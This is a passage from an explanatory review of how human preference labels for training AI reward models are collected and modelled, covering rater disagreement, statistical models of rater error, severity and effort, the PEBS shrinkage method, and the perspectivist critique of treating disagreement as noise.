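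In Anthropic's data, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty had the most weight in the labels, while helpfulness, obedience and free speech had little, as makes sense for data about harmlessness. Reward models trained on these labels ranked 14–21% of the pairs of principles differently from the human labels. When language models trained with those reward models were asked to choose between responses, they ranked 44–71% of the pairs differently from the human labels, about the same as before the training.

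"Arbitrary" is a harsh word for what the first measure captures. Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about harm, so they never saw these principles. The consensus can also rest on one principle while the other 20 are neutral. GPT-4o's arbitrariness was below 1% only because it was compared with its own judgements. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that applying even one principle can take discretion.

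A departure rate of 28.9% means that the labels matched the consensus about 71% of the time. Anthropic's researchers matched its crowdworkers less often, about 63% of the time, although on different items. The measure also treats all of a dataset's raters as one annotator, so the 28.9% could come from a few careless people or from everyone departing from the principles at the same rate.

### More than one acceptable answer

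Most preference tasks make raters choose a winner, even if they would be happy with either response. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. Its 20 Malaysian participants saw three responses to each prompt, judged whether each response was acceptable, and gave a short written reason. The prompts covered topics from Malaysian online discussion, such as language, religion and government. Three participants judged the responses to each of 107 prompts.

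The paper opens with the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Either date could be acceptable, depending on what the question means, but a system that keeps only the most popular answer will discard the other.

For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses each had the support of two or more raters. Keeping only one winner per prompt discarded 30% of the acceptances for the first response, 55% for the second and 80% for the third. The first response won on 57 prompts and had majority support on 79, while the third won on only 14 but had majority support on 73. Chua and colleagues call this loss *preference-validity compression* and argue that the counting method creates part of the winner's lead.

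The counting method exaggerates the lead. On 41% of prompts, two or more responses tied for first place, so the number of wins depends heavily on how the researchers broke ties.

The 79% figure is less informative than it looks, however, because participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted each response at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. About 18% would have had at least two that all three raters accepted, compared with the actual 21.5%. The participants' written reasons make random choice unlikely, but a lenient group with no shared point of view would produce similar counts. Leniency also varied, with averages ranging from 1.3 to 2.7 accepted responses per prompt.

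An ordinary reward model also preserves information about replies other than the winner, since a popular runner-up can score nearly as high. That information is lost when training pushes the language model towards the top score. The study's most useful lesson for preference data is that the question raters answer affects what their labels reveal. A rater who finds both replies to the grieving user acceptable must still choose one in a forced comparison, and the label looks the same as a firm preference.

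### Five raters and one split vote

Suppose the warm reply to the grieving user also suggests a large glass of wine before bed. This is a mistake, because alcohol can help people fall asleep but disrupts sleep later in the night. The practical reply is cooler, but its advice is sound. Amina, Ben and Chloe choose the warm reply, while Dev and Elsa choose the practical one.

At least four different situations would produce this vote.

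| Why the vote split | What would reveal it | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| **Values:** all five notice the mistake, but Amina, Ben and Chloe care more about comfort | They make the same choice next week, and choose comfort in other pairs | Decide whose priorities the model should follow, or let users choose |
| **Instructions:** Amina, Ben and Chloe take "helpful" to mean supportive, while Dev and Elsa take it to mean useful | The raters explain how they read the word, or the vote changes after the developer rewrites the instructions | Clarify the instructions and collect new labels |
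| **Lapse:** Amina, Ben and Chloe are at the end of a long shift and read only the opening lines | They change their answers after a rest | Discard the three labels |
| **Skill:** Amina, Ben and Chloe read carefully but don't know how alcohol affects sleep | They change their answers on learning the fact, and miss similar errors in other health advice | Give Dev's and Elsa's labels more weight on health questions |

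In every case, 60% of labels favour the warm reply, and four of the ten pairs of raters agree. A Bradley–Terry model that fits the vote exactly will score the warm reply about 0.41 higher. Collecting votes from 500 people instead of five would give a more precise estimate of the percentage but wouldn't show why the raters disagree.

Knowing the raters' backgrounds would not do much to explain the disagreement either. If Amina, Ben and Chloe were all under 30, a researcher might report an age difference, but that could be because younger people value comfort more, read the instructions differently, work later shifts or know less about sleep. Some of the five votes might also be non-attitudes, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes.

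A second round of voting would help identify a lapse. To find out whether Dev and Elsa are better judges of sleep advice, the developer needs more questions about sleep and an external criterion.

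## Statistical models of individual raters

Once each rater has judged hundreds of replies, a statistician can model individual raters instead of only counting votes. Depending on the model, the estimate might be a rater's error rate, effort, harshness or detailed preferences. Most of these models compare raters with one another rather than with an external criterion, so what an estimate means depends on what the model assumes the raters have in common.

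### Error rates without an answer key

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating doctors' error rates when nobody knows the correct answers. Suppose raters decide whether replies contain dangerous advice. Each rater has a sensitivity, the share of dangerous replies they flag, and a specificity, the share of safe replies they don't flag. The method starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each rater's sensitivity and specificity. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

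The result can overrule a majority. Say that one rater with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% flags a reply, and two raters with 60% for both pass it. If dangerous and safe replies are equally common, the odds that this one is dangerous are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4 to 1

Sensitivity and specificity are good measures of capacity when the estimated answers are right. The method assumes that raters make their mistakes independently, so its estimates can be wrong when raters share a false belief. If Amina, Ben and Chloe all believe that alcohol is good for sleep, they will pass the same bad replies, and the method will probably classify those replies as safe and count Dev's and Elsa's flags as false alarms. The method also needs every item to have a correct answer, and there may not be one for whether a reply is warm enough.

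The original model also does not account for differences between items, so a rater who happens to get hard items looks inaccurate. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds parameters for each item's difficulty, how well it separates good raters from poor ones, and how easily a rater could guess the answer. It also addresses a second solution that fits the labels equally well, in which every estimated answer is reversed and every accurate rater becomes systematically wrong. The model needs a constraint to rule out this solution.

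### One number for reliability

A different approach adds one number per rater to the Bradley–Terry formula:

p = σ(β_i Δr)

Here Δr is the difference between two replies' scores, σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^−x), and β_i is rater i's rationality parameter. The ordinary formula sets β to 1 for every rater. The table gives the chance that a rater picks the higher-scoring reply.

| β | Score gap of 1 | Score gap of 2 |
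|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 60% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 27% | 12% |

Researchers disagree about what this number measures. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) call it commitment. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) call it trust and cite related work that calls it expertise.

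β can't distinguish inattention, lack of skill and different preferences, because the formula uses the same Δr for every rater. For example, three raters might each compare 100 pairs of replies, with a gap of 1 in the shared score for each pair. The first tosses a coin without reading the replies. The second reads carefully but can't tell good advice from bad. The third cares only about practical advice, and the more practical reply has the higher shared score in 50 of the pairs. All three agree with the shared score about half the time, so all three get a β near 0.

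Repeated judgements would identify the rater who tosses a coin, but might not distinguish between the other two raters. A rater who can't judge advice may still follow a consistent shortcut, such as always choosing the longer reply.

Hosseini and colleagues let a rater's trust parameter go below zero, so that their method can reverse the labels of a rater who is consistently wrong. Training raises a rater's trust when their labels agree with the current reward model and lowers it when they don't. Like Dawid and Skene's method, this one has two equivalent solutions, because reversing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged. They choose between the two by starting with equal trust in every rater and all scores at zero, so that the first update follows the majority.

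The method was tested on simulated raters whose true reward was known. With three reliable raters and one adversary, it recovered the correct ranking in all 200 runs, compared with 36% of runs when the scores started at large random values. With one reliable rater and three adversaries, it never recovered the correct ranking. An adversary who reversed only some answers ended up with trust near zero, much like a careless rater.

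This is a sensible defence against sabotage when most raters are honest and want the same thing, but it could do harm when a minority knows more. If all the questions were like the one about wine before bed, Dev and Elsa would keep disagreeing with the other three. The method would then assign them negative trust and count their rejections of bad advice as votes for it.

### Paying raters for effort

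Liu and colleagues treat commitment as something a rater chooses. In their model, a company can't observe effort directly, so it hides questions with known answers among the ordinary ones, uses the responses to estimate each rater's commitment, and pays a bonus to raters whose estimate is above a threshold.

In one version of the model, a rater with commitment θ has probability θ of answering as the general population would, and otherwise picks at random. If 80% of people prefer reply A, a fully committed rater picks it 80% of the time and a half-committed one 65% of the time. If people are evenly divided, both raters pick A half the time, so their answers can't be used to measure effort. The hidden questions therefore need answers that nearly everyone accepts. They also have to look like ordinary questions, or raters will make an effort only on them.

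Strategic behaviour makes monitoring harder. If raters' effort were fixed, adding hidden questions would quickly make the result of the test almost certain. But a rater who knows about the test can reduce their effort until they are just above the pass mark, where chance affects the result most. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the result shrinks at best in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of hidden questions. At that rate, going from 25 questions to 100 reduces the variance by a factor of only about 2.4.

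To find suitable questions, the researchers took the pairs on which a reward model was most certain. On most of the six datasets, the model matched the human label for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs on which it was most certain. In an experiment with 90 crowdworkers, those who answered every hidden question correctly did better on the remaining questions than those who missed any. The difference was larger than with ordinary attention checks.

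These questions are a better check on effort than the usual ones, but their "known" answers still reflect a consensus, because the reward model learned them from earlier raters. A rater who fails may be careless or may have unusual tastes, and passing shows only that a rater can handle easy cases. The model also has no separate parameter for a rater who tries hard and still can't tell which reply is better.

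### Severity and thresholds

Severity cancels out of a comparison but matters when raters give scores. Exam boards have long had this problem with essay markers, and a common solution is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

P_k is the probability that the rater gives a score of k, θ is the quality of the response, δ is the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, ρ is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the threshold for moving up from k − 1 to k. If the other terms add up to 1, a rater with severity 0 is 2.7 times as likely to give a score of k as k − 1, while a rater with severity 1 is equally likely to give either.

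Rasch models are a type of item response model. Some versions give each rater their own thresholds, which can represent a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. A rater with this habit has thresholds that are far apart, so only a terrible response gets a 1 and only a superb one gets a 7.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied such a model to scores from OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work. Fifteen raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models. Three raters were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

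The correction changed the ranking. T5 had the highest average score of any model, followed by a model trained on news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above every other source, including the summaries people had written. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores misrepresented the models because some had harsher raters than others.

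That explanation is only partly convincing. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a rater who was equally harsh on everything would have lowered all the sources' scores together and hardly affected the ranking. Severity estimates for the same rater also varied from one source to the next. The researchers had to fit the statistical model separately for each source because they could not estimate a joint version, and some of the samples were small. A rater who is unusually "severe" towards one source may simply think its summaries are worse, in which case the correction removes part of the judgement that developers wanted. No evidence outside the ratings shows which ranking is more accurate, and the researchers call their results a proof of concept.

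The case for checking rater severity is still reasonable. Testing companies use large pools of trained, long-serving markers, and some research has found few large rater effects among them. AI projects often hire smaller, less experienced groups, in which a few unusual raters can have more influence.

A severity estimate also changes how to interpret disagreement. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) points out that two raters who differ in severity should give different scores to the same text. This kind of measurement depends on each rater interpreting the questions consistently.

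Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, checked for that consistency in language models. They used a scale built from the answers of 11,143 people, who had rated social media comments on ten questions, from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. The researchers then placed nine language models on the same scale. (Their "severity" is a threshold for calling something hateful, so a high value means flagging less, the reverse of the usual meaning for harm ratings.)

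All nine models flagged comments more readily than the median person. But a single severity did not describe a model well:

- **The question mattered.** Models were quick to apply the general label "hate speech" but reluctant to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence.
- **The order of the questions mattered.** Reversing it made four of the nine models significantly less likely to choose more hateful answers. For one of them, the odds of moving up to the next answer fell by nearly half.
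- **The target mattered.** Of 126 combinations of a model and a targeted group, 82 showed a significant departure from the model's general severity. All nine models were quicker to flag comments about Muslims, for example.

The raters in this study were language models, and human raters may be more or less consistent. The study still shows that a severity estimate can average over differences in how strict a rater is about different groups. A rater who is stricter about one group might be prejudiced, or might recognise insults that others miss.

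*Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* sorts raters of racist texts into clusters with similar perspectives and gives each cluster its own scale from mild to severe, rather than assuming one underlying scale for everyone. Each rater's discrimination parameter reflects how strongly their labels help define the cluster's scale. A rater can have a high value because they share the cluster's mistakes, so a high value does not necessarily indicate expertise.

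### Predicting each rater's choices

A neural network can learn much more about a rater than one or two numbers can express. In the simplest design, all raters share most of the network, but each has a separate output layer, called a head, trained on that person's labels. The head trained on Dev's labels could learn that he likes short replies and marks down bad medical advice. It would need many labels from him, and it would predict his choices without showing which choices reflect knowledge.

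Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, also predicts individual raters' labels. A developer chooses the members of a simulated jury, and the system returns the jury's verdict. For the grieving user, the developer might want several bereavement counsellors on the jury. The method makes this choice explicit, but the developer still has to know which raters judge well.

Distributional preference learning, introduced by Siththaranjan and colleagues in 2023, predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of just one. The mean-and-variance model that Zhang and colleagues tested is an example.

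When raters differ, a reward model fitted to their pooled choices can even favour the reply they like less on average. According to *The Sign Estimator*, this standard approach can give too much influence to weak preferences and too little to strong ones. Suppose three raters each favour the warm reply by 1 point, and a fourth favours the practical reply by 4. On average, the practical reply is ahead by 0.25 points. But the raters' chances of choosing the practical reply are 27%, 27%, 27% and 98%, which average 45%, so the reward model favours the warm reply.

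Whether that is a mistake depends on whether one person's points are comparable with another's. The raters' choices alone don't show whether they are, because a β of 4 with a gap of 1 gives the same choice probabilities as a β of 1 with a gap of 4. The fourth rater may care more, or may just answer more consistently.

Another group of methods assumes that raters fall into a few hidden types. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) trains a separate language model for each type. The algorithm first estimates the probability that each rater belongs to each type. Suppose two types are equally common and a rater has made three choices. If the first type's model gives each choice a probability of 0.8 and the second type's gives each 0.4, the rater has an 89% chance of belonging to the first type (0.8³ = 0.512, against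 0.4³ = 0.064). The algorithm then retrains each type's model, weighting every rater's choices by the probability that the rater belongs to that type, and repeats both steps. A further step combines the models into one that limits how poorly it serves any type of rater.

### What pairwise choices cannot reveal

Hidden types of rater may be impossible to find if each rater makes only one comparison. In a simple proof by Chidambaram and colleagues, half the raters like warmth and the other half dislike it equally strongly. For any pair of replies, one half chooses the warmer reply with some probability p and the other half with probability 1 − p, so the overall split is always 50–50. A group with no preferences at all would produce the same data, however many people took part.

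Their solution is to offer raters three replies. Suppose a warm, a mixed and a practical reply have scores of 2, 0 and −2 for half the raters, and −2, 0 and 2 for the rest. Under the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to three options, the warm and practical replies each get 44% of the choices and the mixed one gets 12%. Raters who choose at random would choose each reply a third of the time.

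Chidambaram and colleagues draw on an earlier theorem to show that one such choice per rater can be enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population. The result assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as warmth and detail, and that the replies vary enough. It identifies how common each set of weights is, but not why people have them. A rater might put a large weight on accuracy because they care more about errors or because they notice more of them.

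Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* without assuming a particular formula for rewards. They prove that no test based on anonymous two-way choices can reliably determine whether an even split comes from lasting disagreement, random answers, or raters who think the replies are equally good but have to pick one.

Two additions to the data would help distinguish lasting disagreement between raters from ties and noise. The first is repeated judgements by the same rater, which Saravanan and colleagues use to measure lasting disagreement as the gap between test–retest and inter-rater agreement, as in the 2Var(p) formula. The second is a "no preference" button, which identifies ties. In their simulations, ties were confused with noise when only repeats were available, and noise was confused with lasting disagreement when only the button was.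 Only the two together reliably identified all three cases.

The method could require too much data. Distinguishing the simulated cases with 95% confidence would take about 9,000 repeated judgements of a single question, according to the paper's formula. This number is a worst-case guarantee, and the simulations used at most 64. Saravanan and colleagues also caution that lasting disagreement doesn't always reflect a difference in values that developers should respect.

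### A worked case: PEBS

PEBS, short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, shows how much a model of individual raters can gain and where the gain comes from. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, starts with one reward model trained on everyone's choices in PRISM. For each rater, the method then fits a straight line from the reward model's scores to that person's own scores on the 100-point scale:

rater's score = slope × reward + offset + error

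The offset is how high or low a rater's scores are in general. The slope is how much their score rises when the reward rises by one unit.

Many raters gave few scores, so their individual lines are unreliable. PEBS therefore pulls each estimate towards the average for all raters. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance of the true values between raters, and V is the uncertainty in this rater's estimate, also expressed as a variance. Suppose a rater seems to score 12 points higher than average, τ² is 100 and V is 50. The weight is 100/150, or two-thirds, and the offset shrinks from 12 to 8. If more ratings reduced V to 10, the offset would shrink only to 10.9. Raj's estimates for PRISM imply a weight on the offset of about 0.56 for a rater with six scores and 0.86 for one with 30.

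Raj tested how well PEBS predicted held-out scores from 1,394 raters. The root-mean-square error was 25.5 points with a single line for all raters and 23.3 with PEBS.

| What varies between raters | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Slope and offset, without shrinkage | 7.02% |
| Slope only, with shrinkage | 0.74% |
| Offset only, with shrinkage | 7.46% |
| Slope and offset, with shrinkage (PEBS) | 8.58% |

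Most of the gain comes from the offset. If someone usually scores 12 points above average, a program can predict their next score from that without reading the reply. Raj also shuffled the reward scores so that they carried no information about the replies, and the gain from the offset remained. Only the smaller gain from the slope required real reward scores.

PEBS doesn't improve predictions of which reply a rater will prefer. The accuracy on pairs was 0.6834 both with and without it, and this had to be so. The offset adds the same amount to both replies, and multiplying both by a positive slope keeps them in the same order. If the shared reward model puts the warm reply first, PEBS puts it first for every rater with a positive slope. (One rater of the 1,394 had a slightly negative slope, which did not affect the measured accuracy.)

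The method can still change how confident a prediction is. The average Bradley–Terry penalty on unseen pairs fell by 5.7%, though the median change was near zero. Raj attributes the improvement to a minority of raters with unusual offsets. This explanation is puzzling because a rater's offset cancels when two of their scores are subtracted, so any change must come from the slopes.

Better calibration may help later stages of training, which use the size of the rewards as well as their order. Raj relabelled pairs using the corrected rewards, trained new models on them, and reports that accuracy on pairs from new users rose by 8.8 points for one model and 12.9 for another. But PEBS alone can't rank the same replies differently for different users, which personalisation usually requires. This is also difficult for other reward models. The best ones chose correctly only 75.9% of the time on a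 2026 benchmark of individual preferences by Ma and colleagues, which Raj cites.

The slope is harder to interpret than the offset. A rater's slope might be shallow because they score everything between 40 and 60, or because they use the whole scale but care about qualities that the shared reward model ignores. Raj concludes that the variation in slopes on PRISM comes mainly from differences in values, not from noise in the ratings. If so, the slope is ambiguous in the same way as β, since it measures both agreement with a shared reward and a habit of scoring.

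Part of the apparent offset may also be temporary. The 8.58% gain comes from randomly splitting each rater's scores, so PEBS could learn from some scores in a conversation and predict others in the same one. When Raj held out whole conversations, the gain fell to 5.88%. Scores from one conversation share a topic and probably a mood, so PEBS may have treated some of the effect of either as a lasting trait. When PEBS learned from a rater's earlier scores and predicted later ones, the gain was 7.55%, so much of the offset lasted at least as long as people took part in the study. P-GenRM, a rival method that groups users by learned prototypes, did better on held-out conversations, with a gain of 8.13%.

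Demographics were a poor substitute for individual estimates. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or English fluency predicted raters' slopes and offsets. Only the link between gender and offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained less than 2% of the variance, so how high people score seems to be mostly an individual habit.

PEBS also reduced error on other datasets. On PluriHarms, the reduction was 9.66%, but adjusting only the offset or only the slope made predictions worse, so the division of the gain on PRISM may not hold everywhere. On MultiPref, which records preferences instead of scores, the gain was just 0.47%. Raj explains that such labels violate the method's statistical assumptions. They also leave much less room for habits of scoring high or low, and PEBS largely captures how raters use the scale.

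### Parameters that stay fixed

Most of these models give each rater one value for the whole dataset. Suppose a rater has a β of 2 when rested and 0.2 when exhausted, and does half the work in each state. On pairs with a score gap of 1, this rater picks the higher-scoring reply 72% of the time, the same as a steady rater with a β of 0.92. A developer might dismiss the first rater as mediocre, even though a shorter shift would have produced much better labels.

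Severity can change too, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) advises test designers to monitor it for drift. A model could represent rater state as a changing parameter by estimating severity separately for each session. This would require enough labels from every session and some way to rule out changes in the items as the cause.

Estimating the parameters more often would not provide an external criterion. If Elsa alone knew which sleep advice was dangerous and the other raters approved of it, Dawid and Skene's method would probably give her a low specificity. The model with a rationality parameter would give her a low or negative β. If the raters gave scores, a Rasch model would rate her as severe and PEBS would give her a negative offset. Each model would describe her labels quite accurately but represent her knowledge as a fault.

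The same formulas could lead to the opposite conclusion if the answers came from sleep research. Elsa's sensitivity and specificity would then measure how often she was right about sleep advice, and her β how reliably she chose the sounder reply.

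## The perspectivist critique and what labels are for

Dawid and Skene's method would misjudge Elsa because it infers the wrong answer. Perspectivists object more fundamentally that many items have no single right answer, so a rater who disagrees with the others may not be mistaken. They want developers to keep such differences in the data.

### From noise to an end in itself

Language researchers traditionally treated disagreement as noise around a hidden true answer. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) describes a gradual move towards predicting the disagreement itself.

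Aroyo and Welty's *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) was an early argument against the older view. They asked crowd workers and medical experts how two terms in a sentence were related. One sentence linked gadolinium agents, which doctors use in scans, to a disease in patients with kidney failure. Some raters chose "cause" and others "side effect", and both readings are reasonable. Another sentence described how, when antibiotics were scarce, DDT was used against the insects that spread typhus. A reader might infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but a more literal reader would not. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement is often a sign that an item is ambiguous. They argued that longer guidelines raise agreement without improving the labels, because the guidelines force raters into choices they may not believe in.

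They also made the much stronger claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and closest to consensus. Their examples don't support this. A sentence can have two good readings, but whether a drug harms people with kidney failure doesn't depend on whether people agree that it does.

The same article disputes the idea that experts give better labels. Across 12 kinds of relation, the crowd's average accuracy was 81% and the experts' was 79%. The experts' average was lower mainly because they scored 31% on one vague relation, "associated with". On the other 11, they averaged 84% and the crowd 80%. The experts' typical mistake was to mark a relation that they knew to be true but that the sentence did not express. Medical knowledge can therefore get in the way when the task is to report what a text says.

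In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) distinguish weak and strong perspectivism. A weak perspectivist collects labels from many people but may then combine them into one. A strong perspectivist keeps every rater's label throughout training or evaluation. Basile and colleagues apply perspectivism to medicine as well as to matters of taste, since doctors grading ovarian cancer slides can have a kappa of only 0.25. They also allow weighting by skill. They count a vote weighted by the raters' estimated reliability as weak perspectivism, and one of their objections to ordinary majority votes is that the real experts may be outnumbered.

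In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the different views cannot all hold. Human label variation covers plausible differences that arise from ambiguity, uncertainty or several acceptable answers, but not errors such as slips of attention.

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) go further in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (the German word means "an end in itself"). They argue that developers should preserve variation because it embodies the diversity of human values, and not only because it can improve a model's performance. This is a good argument for respecting people's values, but a weaker one for valuing variation in labels, because labels also vary when some raters hold false beliefs.

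### Information, legitimacy and preservation

Perspectivists often make three claims together, although each needs its own argument.

The first claim is that disagreement carries information. This is well supported, but mistakes carry information too. If three of five raters approve of advice to drink wine before bed, the developer learns that many users probably share the misconception.

The second claim is that disagreement can be legitimate. Two raters who both know how alcohol affects sleep might still disagree about how much comfort a grieving person needs before any advice. To show that their disagreement is legitimate, a researcher needs evidence beyond the split vote that both answers are acceptable.

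The third is that developers should preserve disagreement, but preserving it in the data is different from preserving it in the model. Storing each rater's label is easy and lets developers decide later how to use them. Training a model to reproduce the raters' disagreement is a bigger step, and a dangerous one if they disagree about a drug dose. Even a legitimate disagreement sometimes has to end in one decision. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court, which issues a single binding ruling but publishes the dissenting opinions.

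Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, object only to suppressing *relevant* disagreement. Their main reasons concern knowledge, since dissenters may have evidence that the majority lacks, including on factual questions. They recommend that people share their justifications as well as their verdicts. This would help Elsa, who could explain what alcohol does to sleep instead of just casting one of five votes.

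### What votes and reliability scores remove

Majority voting gives minority views less than their proportional share of the labels. Suppose 20% of people hold a view, and a random group votes on each item. The minority view wins about 6% of the time with five voters and about 0.4% of the time with 15. Hiring more raters per item therefore makes the minority view rarer in the final labels, whether the people who hold it have different values or better information.

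Critics also charge that reliability scores suppress dissent. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested this on data in which earlier researchers had identified spammers, people whose answers failed quality checks. Of the 22 datasets they considered, only two were suitable. In one, 123 people, including 19 spammers, rated 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 crowd workers, including 40 spammers, answered 16 questions about their own experience of crowd work.

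The researchers ranked the raters by three scores and removed those at the bottom. The first score was a rater's average kappa with the other raters. The second came from MACE, a statistical model that estimates how often a rater gives the true answer instead of spamming. The third came from CrowdTruth, a method developed from Aroyo and Welty's work.

Trusting everyone would have classified 85% of the first group correctly and 81% of the second. None of the scores beat that accuracy on the survey of crowd workers. On the harmful-language data, kappa and MACE did slightly better, but only when the researchers removed fewer than 10% of raters. Once they removed more than about 5%, the average labels generally moved away from those of the honest raters.

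These methods work best against people who answer at random, but most of the real spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. The spammers who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. Someone who always picks the most common answer will agree with others more often than an honest dissenter will. CrowdTruth reduced the variety of answers the most, even though it was meant to defend disagreement. Its original version already labelled workers as low quality if they consistently disagreed with the crowd and with every other worker, as a lone expert would.

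This is good evidence against removing many raters for disagreeing, though it comes from only two datasets. It doesn't show that the dissenters were good judges, because the researchers had no correct answers to check the dissenters' labels against.

*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers often confuse two meanings of "bias": statistical deviation and prejudice. A rater whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased, but if that rater belongs to the community a text is about and understands its context, the average label may be the prejudiced one.

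They suggest checking whether raters give the same answer when an item is repeated, and including some items on which nobody could reasonably disagree. Repeating items would also help developers find non-attitudes, and a rater who consistently dissents would still pass the check. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) uses a perspectivist definition of reliability as consistency regardless of stance, but a consistently wrong rater would also meet that definition.

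### Groups as substitutes for perspectives

Developers who want to preserve perspectives need a way to identify them, and demographic labels are the easiest to collect. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much these labels add. They used 111,780 judgements of whether online comments were toxic, from 5,002 people. Their basic model had a separate output layer for each rater. A second model added a layer for each demographic group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34. A third had the same extra layers, but with people assigned to groups at random.

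The three models had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy out of 100) of 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 for women's labels. The demographic model had no statistically significant advantage for any group.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. In this experiment, the models had already learned from each person's own labels, which left less for group membership to explain. Demographics might still help with a new rater, or with comments that attack a particular group.

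Fazelpour and Fleisher add that belonging to a marginalised group is different from having the insight that people can gain from that position. Similarly, losing a parent might teach someone what helps a mourner, but not every bereaved person is a good judge of advice.

### Asking raters where they stand

An alternative is to ask raters which parts of their background affected a judgement. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) call this reflexive annotating in *Label from Somewhere*, where they tried it with 30 crowd workers. The workers first listed their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how each had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for beauty products. Finally, they highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged them with aspects of their identity and explained why. This took 32 minutes on average.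 The researchers later interviewed five of the workers for an hour each.

Which aspects of identity mattered depended on the text. One Black woman tagged her gender when she objected to the job advertisement's reference to a male-dominated executive team, and her ethnicity when she objected to the beauty advertisement's assumptions about skin colour. A fixed demographic profile would have been the same for both judgements. People could also react in opposite ways to the same phrase. A promise of "flawless fairness" made one woman feel good, while another took it to mean that she wasn't pretty enough.

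Several workers described the limits of their own view. One admitted overlooking the needs of disabled people. Another had rated the job advertisement "very fair" but, on reflection, noticed that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual applicants.

The exercise had drawbacks. Some workers revisited painful memories or felt guilty about their advantages, and others wrote almost nothing. The tags were also imperfect. One worker criticised the exclusion of people on low incomes but tagged the comment "gender".

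The study shows that raters can supply information that a demographic form would miss. Because there was no comparison group, we can't tell whether reflection improved their judgements. The instructions also asked people to connect their judgements to their identity, and the researchers deliberately filled both texts with cues about fairness. The worker who noticed the language requirement might have done so on any second reading. Since the problem was in the text all along, noticing it seems to reflect capacity at least as much as perspective.

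The average session covered two texts and cost about £4.80 at the study's pay rate of £9 an hour. Arzberger and colleagues suggest reserving the method for high-stakes or morally complex cases.

### Honest mistakes

Perspectivists accept that some variation is error, but they tend to define error as carelessness or confusion about the task. Plank gives slips of attention as an example. Xu and colleagues list sloppiness, misunderstood instructions and technical problems. In their account, legitimate variation comes from ambiguity and subjectivity.

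Amina, Ben and Chloe fit neither category easily if they don't know how alcohol affects sleep. They haven't been careless, but their belief is false, so it isn't just a perspective. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) comes closer to covering this case because it includes misinformation among the causes of error.

Plank describes separating errors from meaningful variation as an open challenge, and Basile and colleagues ask when it is possible at all. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* suggests, as a partial answer, that researchers decide in advance which disagreements are acceptable and state those limits openly. Raters might reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". Setting such limits for the reply to the grieving user requires deciding what the label should contribute.

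### Three reasons to listen to a rater

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters' judgements and argues that developers need to know why those judgements should count before they can choose raters, check their work or combine their labels.

**Extension.** Raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. Suppose a company wants its model to offer one sentence of sympathy and then practical advice. A good rater works out what the designers would want in a new case. An experienced bereavement counsellor who keeps rewarding longer condolences could be worse at this than a novice who understands the policy. The relevant capacity is understanding someone else's intentions, and the designers can easily check it by comparing a rater's answers with their own. OpenAI's team took this approach with InstructGPT, and wrote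 that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

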